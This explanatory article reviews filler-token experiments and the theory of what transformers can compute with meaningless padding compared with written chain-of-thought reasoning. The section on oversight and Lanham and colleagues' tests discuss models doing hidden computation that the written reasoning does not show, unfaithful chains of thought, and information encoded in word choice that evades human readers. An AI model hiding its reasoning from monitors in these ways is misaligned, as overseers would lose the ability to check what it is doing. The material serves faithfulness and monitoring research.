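# Filler-token and extra-compute baselines: testing whether language models gain from computation or from reasoning

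## What a filler-token test compares

A filler-token test measures whether a large language model answers questions correctly more often when the experimenter puts meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the model's answer. Researchers use the test to find out why language models are more accurate on most benchmarks when they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before answering.

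A chain of thought might improve a model's answers for two reasons. It breaks the problem into steps and records intermediate results, and it also gives the model more computation. A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it processes, so writing 200 words before answering takes far more computation than answering at once, whatever the words are. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, ask how much of the gain comes from human-like breaking down of the task and how much from the extra computation that additional text allows. Filler tokens remove the steps and intermediate results but keep a good part of the extra computation.

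### How a model can use meaningless text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (a word, a part of a word, a punctuation mark), and each token occupies one position in the sequence. At each position the model starts from a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for the token there, and passes it up through a stack of layers. In DeepSeek-V3, one of the models that Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined, the vector has 7,168 numbers and the stack has 61 layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes a standard layer, leaving out some housekeeping operations, as

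x_output = x_input + Feedforward(Attention(x_input))

Because every layer adds to the same running vector, researchers call that vector the residual stream.

The feedforward part works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. At position *i*, the model computes weights for positions 1 to *i* that sum to 1, and takes in a weighted average of what those positions hold. So the vector at position *i* after a given layer depends only on the vectors at positions 1 to *i* after the layer below. After the last layer, the model turns the last position's vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the layers again at the new position.

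Brauer and colleagues used questions like "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" A model that must answer immediately can look up 74 and 6 and add them only at the positions of the question and the answer. Ten dots after the question add ten more positions, each of which passes through all the layers and can attend to the question. One of them could end up with 74 in its vector and another with 6, and the position that produces the answer can attend to both. The dots are the same for every question, but the vectors computed at their positions differ. Brauer and colleagues did find numbers like these at the filler positions.

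A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that filler at the start of the prompt should not help, because tokens there cannot attend to a question that comes later. Placing filler before the question is therefore a simple way to test whether filler helps by giving the model more computation to use on the question.

### One question in three formats

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on generated arithmetic problems such as this one, in which // means division rounded down to a whole number:

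(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The correct answer is 2034. The table shows the three conditions; the chain of thought in it is an invented one.

| Condition | Text between problem and answer | Source of that text |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | None | – |
| Filler | Filler: 1 2 3 … 100 | The experimenter, identical for every problem |
| Chain of thought | −35 × 23 = −805. −805 // 30 = −27. −27 × −68 = 1836. −65 − 1836 = −1901. 77 + 56 = 133. 133 + 1901 = 2034. | The model, different for every problem |

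In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) define filler as text that is "identical for every problem". A list of animal names and a row of dots both qualify, because neither carries any information about the particular problem. Repeating the question is a different intervention, since the repeated text changes with the question.

Getting a model to answer immediately takes some work. Greenblatt tells the model to give "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number", but models sometimes disobey instructions of this kind, particularly on harder problems. Experimenters therefore add few-shot examples, which are solved problems placed in the prompt ahead of the test question, in the format they want the model to copy. Greenblatt uses ten and Brauer and colleagues use five. In the filler condition the examples of Baherwani and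 colleagues contain the filler as well, and the immediate-answer condition drops it from both places, so that the two prompts otherwise match. (Greenblatt's filler prompt also has a sentence telling the model that the filler gives it extra space to process the problem. That is one more difference between the conditions, and a careful test has to rule it out as the cause.)

The other device is prefilling. The experimenter writes the start of the model's reply, usually "Answer:", and the model continues from there, which leaves it no natural place to reason in words. If a model normally reasons in a separate section before replying, the experimenter has to suppress that section too. Brauer and colleagues do this for one model by prefilling an empty section. Some companies do not allow prefilling, so for their models Greenblatt puts "Answer:" at the end of the user's message, which is a weaker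 safeguard. If the model reasons anyway, the experimenter can discard the reply, but the remaining replies will tend to be to easier problems, so the measured accuracy will be too high.

### What the filler costs

The arithmetic is easy to estimate. For each token, a model multiplies each parameter it uses (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts) by some input and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, as *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) explains. For *n* filler tokens:

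operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × *n*

The rule counts only active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active. For that model, 100 filler tokens require 2 × 37 billion × 100, or about 7.4 trillion operations. Using the total parameter count would make the figure about 18 times too high. The rule also omits the computation attention uses to compare positions, which grows with the length of the text but is small for short prompts.

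Two details can make this count wrong. First, *n* counts tokens, and spaces and numerals can be separate tokens. Baherwani and colleagues find that counting from 1 to 100 takes approximately 200 tokens, which in DeepSeek-V3 would double the computation to 14.8 trillion operations. Second, the few-shot examples can contain filler too. If ten examples each contain 100 filler tokens, the prompt has eleven stretches of filler, including the one after the test question, and the model uses about 81 trillion operations on them. The model can work on the test question only during that last stretch.

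Written reasoning takes about the same amount of computation per token. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) applies the same factor of two to the tokens a model generates while reasoning. A filler as long as the chain of thought it replaces therefore takes about the same amount of arithmetic. However, the model can process all the positions of a fixed filler in parallel, while it has to produce a chain of thought one token at a time.

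### The share of the gain that filler reproduces

Let *N* be a model's accuracy with an immediate answer, *F* its accuracy with filler and *C* its accuracy with a chain of thought, all on the same questions. The filler gain is *F* − *N*, in percentage points. The share of the chain-of-thought gain that filler reproduces is

(*F* − *N*) / (*C* − *N*)

If a model had *N* = 40%, *F* = 46% and *C* = 90%, filler would add 6 points and a chain of thought would add 50, so filler would recover 6/50, or 12%, of the benefit of a chain of thought. Pfau and colleagues describe one of their own results this way, reporting that filler recovered 90% of the benefit, though in a small model that they had trained to use filler.

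The share is nearly worthless when *C* is close to *N*. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 40%, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If a chain of thought added only 4 points, a filler gain of 2 points would give a share of 50% but might well be noise. Asking the same questions in every condition reduces this problem because the experimenter can compare results question by question. The share is negative if filler lowers accuracy while a chain of thought raises it. It also applies only to the filler and length tested, since dots and numbers can give different values of *F* in the same model.

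The 12% also doesn't isolate the effect of extra computation, because inserting tokens shifts the positions of all later tokens and changes where attention goes. For that reason, Baherwani and colleagues decline to attribute a filler gain "to extra computation alone".

### Why the remainder is not simply reasoning quality

A chain of thought differs from filler in a second way that has little to do with how good the text is. The test therefore does not show that the other 88% comes from good reasoning, meaning sensible steps in a sensible order.

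The arithmetic problem shows the difference. Five of its six operations form a chain, each using the result of the one before: multiply, divide, multiply, subtract, subtract. The sixth, 77 − −56, can happen at any time before the end. When the model writes "−805", those tokens become new input to the first layer, and the model can use all its layers again for the division. After it writes "−27", it can use them all again for the next multiplication.

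Filler never does this, because "42" follows "41" whatever the model has computed. If a result first appears at layer 40 of some filler position, a later position can use it only at layer 41 or above. All five steps therefore have to fit, one after another, within the model's fixed number of layers, however many filler tokens are added. This is still true if the model generates the dots itself, since the token fed back in is still a dot.

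Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) state in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that information from a transformer's later layers can get back to earlier ones only through a chain of thought. They use the concept of serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that, if written tokens count as readable and internal vectors as unreadable, the serial depth a standard transformer can reach without writing anything is proportional to its number of layers. Filler tokens let the model compute more in parallel but leave that depth essentially unchanged.

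So the 88% includes at least some computation, of the serial kind that filler cannot supply. It also includes whatever the text's content contributes, such as a good choice of method, and the test cannot separate the two. A third component is the model's unfamiliarity with filler. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, suggest that a long row of dots may hurt accuracy because little in the training data resembles it, whereas worked solutions in words are common there. A model might be able to use extra positions but have no practice using dots, so the 12% is not an upper limit on what extra computation could do for it.

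### What depends on the answer

The test can help evaluate new reasoning methods. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a method in which a model reasons in abstract tokens with no human-readable meaning. If such a model does better than when it answers immediately, the abstract tokens may be carrying useful intermediate results, or the model may only be benefiting from the extra positions. Comparing the abstract tokens with fixed filler of the same length helps distinguish these explanations. If the filler does just as well, the gain is not evidence that the choice of tokens matters, and the filler is faster to run because the model does not have to generate it.

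The other use concerns oversight. Developers and researchers read chains of thought to check what a model is doing, which works only if the text is faithful, meaning it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues introduced their filler test for this reason. If meaningless tokens raise accuracy, a model can do useful computation at positions where the text doesn't show it, and it might do the same while writing a chain of thought that reads well. Pfau and colleagues add that the most widely used alignment methods evaluate only the tokens a model outputs, so they would miss this computation.

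How worrying a filler gain is depends on the task. A gain shows that a model can compute something without writing it down, but not that it does so when it can write out its reasoning. The limit on serial depth also helps the overseer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a model has to put some of its reasoning into the text when a problem needs a longer chain of dependent steps than its layers can hold. A filler gain of zero is only partly reassuring, because a filler test cannot detect two other ways a chain of thought can mislead, both listed by Lanham and colleagues. The model may have settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning, or it may encode information in its choice of words that a human reader would not notice.

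## The first tests, 2022 to 2023: replacing a chain of thought with dots

The first experiment with dots is a small part of the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers put eight solved problems in the prompt with the reasoning written out. Large models then wrote out their reasoning for new problems and solved more of them. Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM solved 56.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, up from 17.9%.

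The gain from chain-of-thought prompting might have come from extra computation, since a model that writes out its working uses more tokens on harder problems. To test this, Wei and colleagues added a "variable compute only" condition, in which the model wrote only a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem.

These dots gave the model much less extra computation than the written reasoning did. In one of the paper's examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans of 3 balls each. The equation 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 has 14 characters, counting spaces, while the written reasoning has 88. Tokenizers also tend to merge several dots into one token, which would leave even fewer extra positions. Longer equations got more dots, so the number of dots carried a little information about the problem, which should not happen in a strict filler test.

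LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, solved the following percentages of the problems in four sets of maths word problems.

| Condition | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Dots | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

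LaMDA scored 0.1 to 1.9 points lower with dots than when it answered immediately, while a chain of thought raised its score by 6.5 to 14.7 points. PaLM's GSM8K score was also about the same with dots as without. Results outside mathematics were similar. When LaMDA had to join the last letters of two words ("Lady Gaga" gives "ya"), it was right 5.8% of the time with an immediate answer, 7.2% with dots and 77.5% with a chain of thought. The largest change from dots on any task was a drop from 80.8% to 74.2% when PaLM planned actions for a robot. That test has only 120 questions, so the drop is about eight questions.

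The equation-only condition tests whether the model needs anything from a chain of thought besides the equation. On SVAMP and ASDiv, where problems take few steps, the equation alone recovered 78% and 89% of the chain-of-thought gain. On GSM8K it recovered nothing. Wei and colleagues believe that GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation in one go. In their example, a ping pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20, and LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. (The equation is wrong and so is the arithmetic. It actually comes to 9, which happens to be the right answer.)

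The equation-only scores are also a useful comparison for the dots, because the equations and dots have the same number of characters. On SVAMP, LaMDA solved 35.1% of the problems with equations and 28.0% with dots.

In the remaining condition, the model gives its answer before its reasoning. The worked examples in the prompt might still help the model retrieve relevant knowledge, but it can't use its own reasoning to reach an answer it has already given. Scores stayed close to those for immediate answers, so reasoning in the examples is not enough, and the model has to write its own before it answers.

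### Filler as long as the reasoning

A year later, Lanham and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, extended the test to more tasks and many lengths of filler. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of responses people prefer. For each question, they sampled 100 chains of thought, all starting from "Let's think step by step". They then asked the model, in a further message, for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability it gave each option. The prompt contained no solved examples.

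For the filler condition, they replaced the chain of thought with copies of one token, a space followed by three periods. They started with no filler and added five tokens at a time, up to the length of the longest of the 100 chains for the question. This removed the main weakness of the 2022 test, because the model now had as many positions as its own reasoning would have given it.

All eight tasks were multiple choice. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with a chain of thought, and the gain in points.

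| Task | Content | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28 | 43 | 15.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 59 | 63 | 4.4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68 | 71 | 3.8 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 82 | 84 | 2.7 |
| ARC (Challenge) | Harder school science | 88 | 90 | 2.3 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil service exam | 42 | 43 | 1.0 |
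| ARC (Easy) | Easier school science | 96 | 96 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |

Dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight tasks. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy fell slightly as the number of dots increased. Written reasoning raised accuracy on AQuA by 15 points, but filling the same number of positions with dots did not improve it.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

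The filler test was one of four that Lanham and colleagues ran, each to check for a different way a chain of thought could misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

The model might have settled on an answer before writing anything. To check for this, the researchers cut each chain of thought off after every sentence in turn, asked for an answer, and counted how often it matched the answer after the full chain. From these counts they calculated a score that is near 0 if the answer rarely changes, however little of the chain remains. AQuA scored 0.44 and ARC (Easy) 0.02. The chain of thought changed the model's answer on more than 60% of AQuA questions, but on fewer than 10% of those in OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets. This mostly rules out the possibility that the model wrote its AQuA reasoning to fit an answer it had already chosen, but it doesn't rule that out for the school science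 questions in the other three sets.

On LogiQA, which had the second-highest score (0.26), a chain of thought changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point. A filler test that measures only accuracy would miss an effect like this, because filler could also correct some answers and make as many others wrong, leaving accuracy unchanged.

In the second intervention, a separate model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the assistant continued the chain from there. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The corrupted chain changed the 24% to 20%, and the assistant went on to calculate 6%. Since 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%. A chain with one wrong sentence gives the model roughly as many positions as the original, so when the mistake changes the answer, the model is using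 what the text says as well as the extra computation. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as before, with AQuA highest at 0.52 and ARC (Easy) lowest at 0.07.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the gains came from a code hidden in the model's choice of words or punctuation. They had a language model reword the first part of each chain without seeing the question, and the assistant then continued from the reworded part. They did not reword whole chains, because the last sentences usually state the answer. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, so such a code is unlikely to explain the gains.

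They also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, larger models also changed their answers less often, and all models changed them less often on easier sums. A plausible reason is that a more capable model can already answer more of the questions without extra computation, so adding it, whether through words or dots, helps little on those questions.

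Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, and they note that their list of possible explanations may be incomplete.

### Why "mostly"

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023), a blog post on work done at Redwood Research, tested the same idea on OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Sachan had the models write the filler themselves, to keep the format closer to a chain of thought. One prompt told the models to count to 10 before answering and gave three solved examples that showed the counting. Other prompts asked for the first letters of the alphabet. Sachan also tried rows of dots and stock phrases such as "Certainly, I can assist you with that", but dropped both after poor early results.

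GPT-4 attempted four kinds of problem: GSM8K, the next term of a quadratic sequence, the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and sums of 10 to 15 small numbers. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 10 points with filler. Sachan checked this gain with McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions a model gets right only with filler to the number it gets right only without filler. The gain was strongly significant, and a second prompt format gave similar results. Quadratic sequences showed no gain, and the divisor results were noisy. Sachan describes the addition results as having no obvious trend in one place and as a weak improvement in another.

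Sachan also tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on some of the same problems and found no benefit. Both models often got the filler wrong, for instance by skipping a number while counting to 20. For the GPT-3 family, Sachan used 13 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and measured the probability of the correct answer, which can reveal changes too small to alter the answer. Filler gave no benefit on these tasks either. Sachan later thought Big-Bench Hard was a poor choice, because its tasks mostly need steps that depend on one another, and filler adds only parallel computation.

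The GSM8K gain is hard to explain with that account. Sachan could most easily describe how filler would help with finding greatest common divisors. Each position could test a different candidate divisor, and a later layer could pick the largest that works. GPT-4 showed no clear gain on that task, but it did gain on GSM8K's word problems, which Sachan counts among the tasks that depend on serial steps.

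Readers of the post offered other explanations. One suggested that RLHF had made GPT-4 worse at mathematics, and that strange text pushed it back towards its earlier behaviour. Sachan replied that GPT-3.5 had also gone through RLHF and showed no such effect. Another reader thought GPT-4 might be the first model large enough to have learned to use filler. The gain could also have come from replies that included a line of working, since GPT-4 generated everything after the question, with no prefilled "Answer:" to hold it to the format. The gain is best treated as an unexplained result on one benchmark.

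### What the null results support

Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone does not explain why a chain of thought works. Lanham and colleagues concluded that models do not use the extra computation for helpful unstated reasoning. The evidence supports both conclusions for the models, filler and tasks tested, but it is much weaker evidence that language models in general cannot use filler. Pfau and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the results could reflect a limit of transformers, but that the ability to use filler might instead appear only in larger models, or the benchmarks might not have suited filler.

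The benchmarks are a serious problem for the 2023 results. On seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight tasks, even a full chain of thought added less than 5 points, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy, so there was little or no gain for filler to reproduce. On the eighth, AQuA, the model scored 28% without reasoning, while guessing among the five options would give about 20%. Most of the problems may have been too hard for the model to benefit from extra computation. Baherwani and colleagues later saw this with Qwen3-235B, an open model that gained nothing from filler on arithmetic problems it almost always got wrong, but did gain on counting variables in code. AQuA is also small. The version that Wei and colleagues used has 254 questions, and on a set that size a filler gain of 1.5 points, a tenth of the chain-of-thought gain, would be about four questions.

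LaMDA's results on MAWPS are better evidence. Its immediate answers were right 43% of the time and a chain of thought added 14.7 points, so there was room for dots to show an effect. But most of that gain came from MultiArith, one of the four subsets of MAWPS, whose problems take several operations. A chain of thought raised LaMDA's accuracy from 7.6% to 44.9% on MultiArith, but only from 73.2% to 76.2% on problems with a single operation. If the operations depend on one another, most of the gain comes from serial computation, which filler cannot supply.

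Still, the choice of benchmark cannot be the whole explanation. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tested small open models on MMLU and ARC (Challenge) without solved examples. Filler tokens raised scores by up to 12.4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but by much less in larger models.

Unfamiliar input is another possible cause. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, suggested that an ordinary model may never have learned to use the positions that dots provide. They also saw no gain from putting 10 or 50 periods before the answers of standard one-billion-parameter models. Strange text may also distract a model, as the drops on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA suggest. If distraction lowers the score by 3 points and extra computation raises it by 3, the measured gain is zero even though the model is using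 the filler. Sachan's stock phrases are weak evidence against this explanation, since models have seen openings like "Certainly, I can assist you with that" many times and these did not help either. However, Sachan tried them only briefly.

If dots are unfamiliar to a model, even the narrower conclusion about chains of thought is in doubt, because the model might do useful background computation while writing sentences but not while reading dots.

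A lack of examples might also explain some of the results. Lanham and colleagues didn't show the model any solved problems containing dots, so the prompt gave no indication of what the dots were for. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B four-digit multiplications, filler such as random numbers or the digits of pi lowered accuracy without examples but raised it with ten examples. But Wei and colleagues used examples in 2022, Sachan used three, and most of their results were also null.

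Greenblatt's later tests in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* included two of the models from 2023, this time with ten examples.

| Model | Problems | Immediate answer | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Arithmetic | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Competition maths | 10.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4 | Arithmetic | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4 | Competition maths | 16.6% | 16.9% |

The scores are low, so most of these problems may have been too hard for the models. Greenblatt did not use GSM8K, so the table does not show whether GPT-4's 10-point gain was real. But it makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a general ability to use filler that the earlier prompts failed to bring out. With the same prompts and competition problems, the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, rose from 45% to 51%. The transformer design is not the obstacle either, since Pfau and colleagues trained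 a small transformer to solve a problem with dots that it could not solve without them.

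## What extra token positions can and cannot compute

Theorists have worked out a good deal about which problems filler can help a model solve. Filler adds hardly any serial depth, so a filler test should show no gain from computation on a problem that needs more dependent steps than the model's layers can perform, even if the model uses filler perfectly.

### Two small problems

Counting how many of 50 pairs of numbers add up to 100 requires 50 sums, none of which depends on another. If 50 filler tokens follow the list, each filler position can attend to one pair and add it in the same few layers, and the position that produces the answer can then count the sums that equal 100. A list of 100 pairs needs twice as many positions but no more layers.

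Another task is to find the final order of five cards in a row after a list of 50 swaps, such as "exchange the cards in places 2 and 5". A person would need the order after swap 17 to carry out swap 18. A transformer that works the same way, with one layer for each swap, needs 50 layers with or without filler, unless it writes down the order as it goes.

The model can track the cards faster, though, by combining swaps in pairs. It works out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2 at the same time as that of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, then combines the results in pairs again. Fifty swaps take six rounds this way. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) cites a general result of this kind: a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.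 The number of rounds still rises by one each time the list doubles, so a model with a fixed number of layers can only use this method on lists up to a certain length.

A running total looks serial on paper, but attention can compute the sum by averaging over all the numbers at once. The steps a person would write out are therefore a poor guide to how serial a problem is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how little extra tokens add to serial depth. They count elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, along the longest path through the model. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, their upper limit is

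11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens. Going from 1,024 tokens to 2,048 adds 20 operations to a path of about 11,500, or 0.2%. There is a small increase because attention has to add up numbers from all the positions, and adding twice as many in pairs takes one more round.

### AC0 and TC0

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn a string of zeros and ones into an answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means that the depth stays the same however long the input is, and polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*⁵.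 An AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.

TC0 has the same conditions but also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates make counting possible. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute majority, so TC0 is the larger class (see the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). Counting the pairs that add up to 100 is in TC0. The card problem probably isn't, but nobody has proved this. Nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most claims that a transformer cannot solve some problem without a chain of thought therefore depend on a widely believed but unproved conjecture.

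A transformer that reads *n* positions and answers immediately stays inside TC0 if each of its numbers uses O(log *n*) bits, which is enough to tell the positions apart. The proof replaces each layer with a small circuit. Attention is the hardest part to replace because averaging *n* numbers requires the kind of counting that majority gates provide. The number of layers is fixed, so the stacked circuits have fixed depth. If the number of bits is fixed too, the model falls inside AC0.

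Pfau and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to filler tokens. If a question has *n* tokens and the experimenter adds *n*³ filler tokens, the transformer's input is roughly *n*³ tokens long. If the size of the circuit that imitates the transformer is the square of the input length, it is now about *n*⁶, which is still polynomial in *n*, and the circuit's depth is unchanged. A polynomial number of filler tokens therefore cannot take a transformer out of TC0.

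### Why a long enough chain of thought can leave TC0

The argument fails for a chain of thought because each new token depends on a full pass through the layers. A circuit that simulates the whole process needs a copy of the transformer for every token, each feeding the next, so its depth grows with the length of the text.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one place at a time. Each token records one step, including the symbol written and the direction of the move. The transformer adds up the moves so far to get the machine's current place on the tape. It then finds the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol written then.

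What a transformer can compute depends on the length of the chain. With a number of tokens proportional to *n*, it can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one pass over the input, including the card problem. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P. But according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, if the chain grows only with the logarithm of *n*, about ten tokens for an input of 1,000, the transformer can still solve only problems in TC0. The constructions assume an idealised transformer, in which attention picks out the highest-scoring positions exactly and normalisation is slightly more flexible than usual.

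*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer that writes *T* tokens can imitate any circuit with *T* gates. London and Kanade's construction for filler also gives each gate its own token, plus one for each connection between gates. Filler positions compute all the gates at one level of the circuit together, and each level takes two of the transformer's layers, so a model with 61 layers, such as DeepSeek-V3, could imitate a circuit of 30 levels. A chain of thought computes one gate after another, so the circuit can have as many levels as it has gates.

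### Nested choices

Filler can still be useful for problems inside TC0. One way to see how is to write a problem as a logical statement and look at its quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every". Suppose a railway serves 20 towns, and the question is whether there is a town from which a traveller can reach every town by taking exactly two trains. In symbols:

∃*a* ∀*b* ∃*c*: a train runs from *a* to *c*, and a train runs from *c* to *b*

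Suppose the claim to check is that there is a town *a* such that for every town *b* there is a town *c* where the traveller can change trains. Its quantifier depth is 3 because the three choices are nested. With 20 towns, there are 20³ = 8,000 combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. Given one filler token per combination, each position can check whether both trains run for its combination. Later layers combine the results from positions that share the same *a* and *b* to check whether any *c* works, then combine those that share the same *a* to check whether every *b* works. A final step checks whether any *a* does. More towns would need many more positions, but the number of stages would stay the same.

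In general, *n*ᵏ filler positions can hold every combination of *k* choices from *n* items. Pfau et al. (2024) described this idea for transformers with a suitable position encoding. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a full construction that needs no position encoding. Its pooling step uses the fact that attention can return the fraction of positions where a statement is true. The statement is true at some position if the fraction is above zero, at every position if it is one, and at a majority of positions if it is above a half. Circuits in TC0 can compute this majority, but circuits in AC0 cannot.

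If each combination gets its own position, the number of positions grows quickly. Three choices among 100 items take a million positions. A long filler prompt, with 300 tokens, would cover all ordered pairs from 17 items, or all ordered triples from 6. A transformer does not always need one position per combination, because attention at a single position can search through many items. One position per pair is enough for the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero.

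### Exactly how much filler adds

Merrill and Sabharwal use this construction to prove that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Earlier work had shown only that they can't solve problems outside TC0. The theorem applies to transformers whose numbers have about log *n* bits and whose attention heads average over only the highest-scoring positions. Here TC0 is "uniform", meaning that one simple procedure must generate the circuits for all input lengths. Without this requirement, a circuit could have the answers built in.

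They also prove that a transformer with polynomial filler can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ if it can repeat a block of its layers about (log *n*)ᵈ times, a technique called looping. Here *d* is any whole number of 1 or more, and TCᵈ allows circuits with a depth of about (log *n*)ᵈ. One such problem is whether any route connects two towns on a railway map. Each repetition can double the length of the routes the model has checked, so ten repetitions are enough for about 1,000 towns. As *d* grows, these classes approach NC, the problems that a very large number of processors can solve quickly together. A polynomial chain of thought can solve more than this, unless NC turns out to equal P.

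None of this proves that a transformer needs the filler, since it might be able to solve everything in TC0 without it. London and Kanade prove that filler adds power to transformers with a fixed number of layers, vectors whose length grows with log *n*, and numbers with a fixed number of bits. These transformers can solve everything in AC0 with polynomially many filler tokens, which the paper calls pause tokens, but not without filler. A circuit whose size is at most some fixed power of *n* can imitate a transformer without filler, and AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits.

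This proof allows a separate, arbitrary set of parameters for each input length. When a single procedure has to generate them all, London and Kanade prove a weaker result, for one fixed number of layers at a time and with a quasi-polynomial number of filler tokens, 2 to the power (log *n*)ᶜ for some constant *c*. With *c* = 2 and *n* = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ tokens. They could not prove a gap for numbers with log *n* bits because the known lower bounds on the size of TC0 circuits are too weak. That case is more realistic, although standard number formats have more than log *n* bits at the input lengths London and Kanade could feasibly train on.

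Another of their results confirms that width cannot replace depth. For any given number of layers, a transformer with some larger number of layers can solve problems that the shallower one cannot, even when both have polynomially many filler tokens. The result applies to transformers that compute with a fixed number of bits per value, and it does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these assumptions matter. With polynomial filler, models with idealised attention can solve the same problems as models with the softmax attention used in practice, and longer vectors do not help once each position has enough bits to identify it. What the model can solve then depends only on its depth and on whether the number of bits is fixed or grows with the input. Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers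 of a reasonable size cannot solve all of TC0 without filler, because attention among *n* positions makes about *n*² comparisons per layer, while a TC0 circuit can have *n*³ or *n*¹⁰ gates. The existing constructions do not establish the smallest amount of filler that a given problem needs, so experimenters cannot use the theory to work out whether 100 tokens should be enough.

### From a possible solution to a model that uses it

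All of these theorems are about whether some setting of the parameters solves a problem, not whether training finds such a setting or whether a model already in use has one.

London and Kanade's experiment bears on the question of training. They trained small transformers with two layers to decide whether a string of 20 to 300 bits contains an odd number of ones, a problem called parity. A two-layer circuit can solve it by first checking, for every *j*, whether the string has at least *j* ones. If *t*ⱼ is 1 when it does and 0 when it does not, then

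parity = *t*₁ − *t*₂ + *t*₃ − *t*₄ + …

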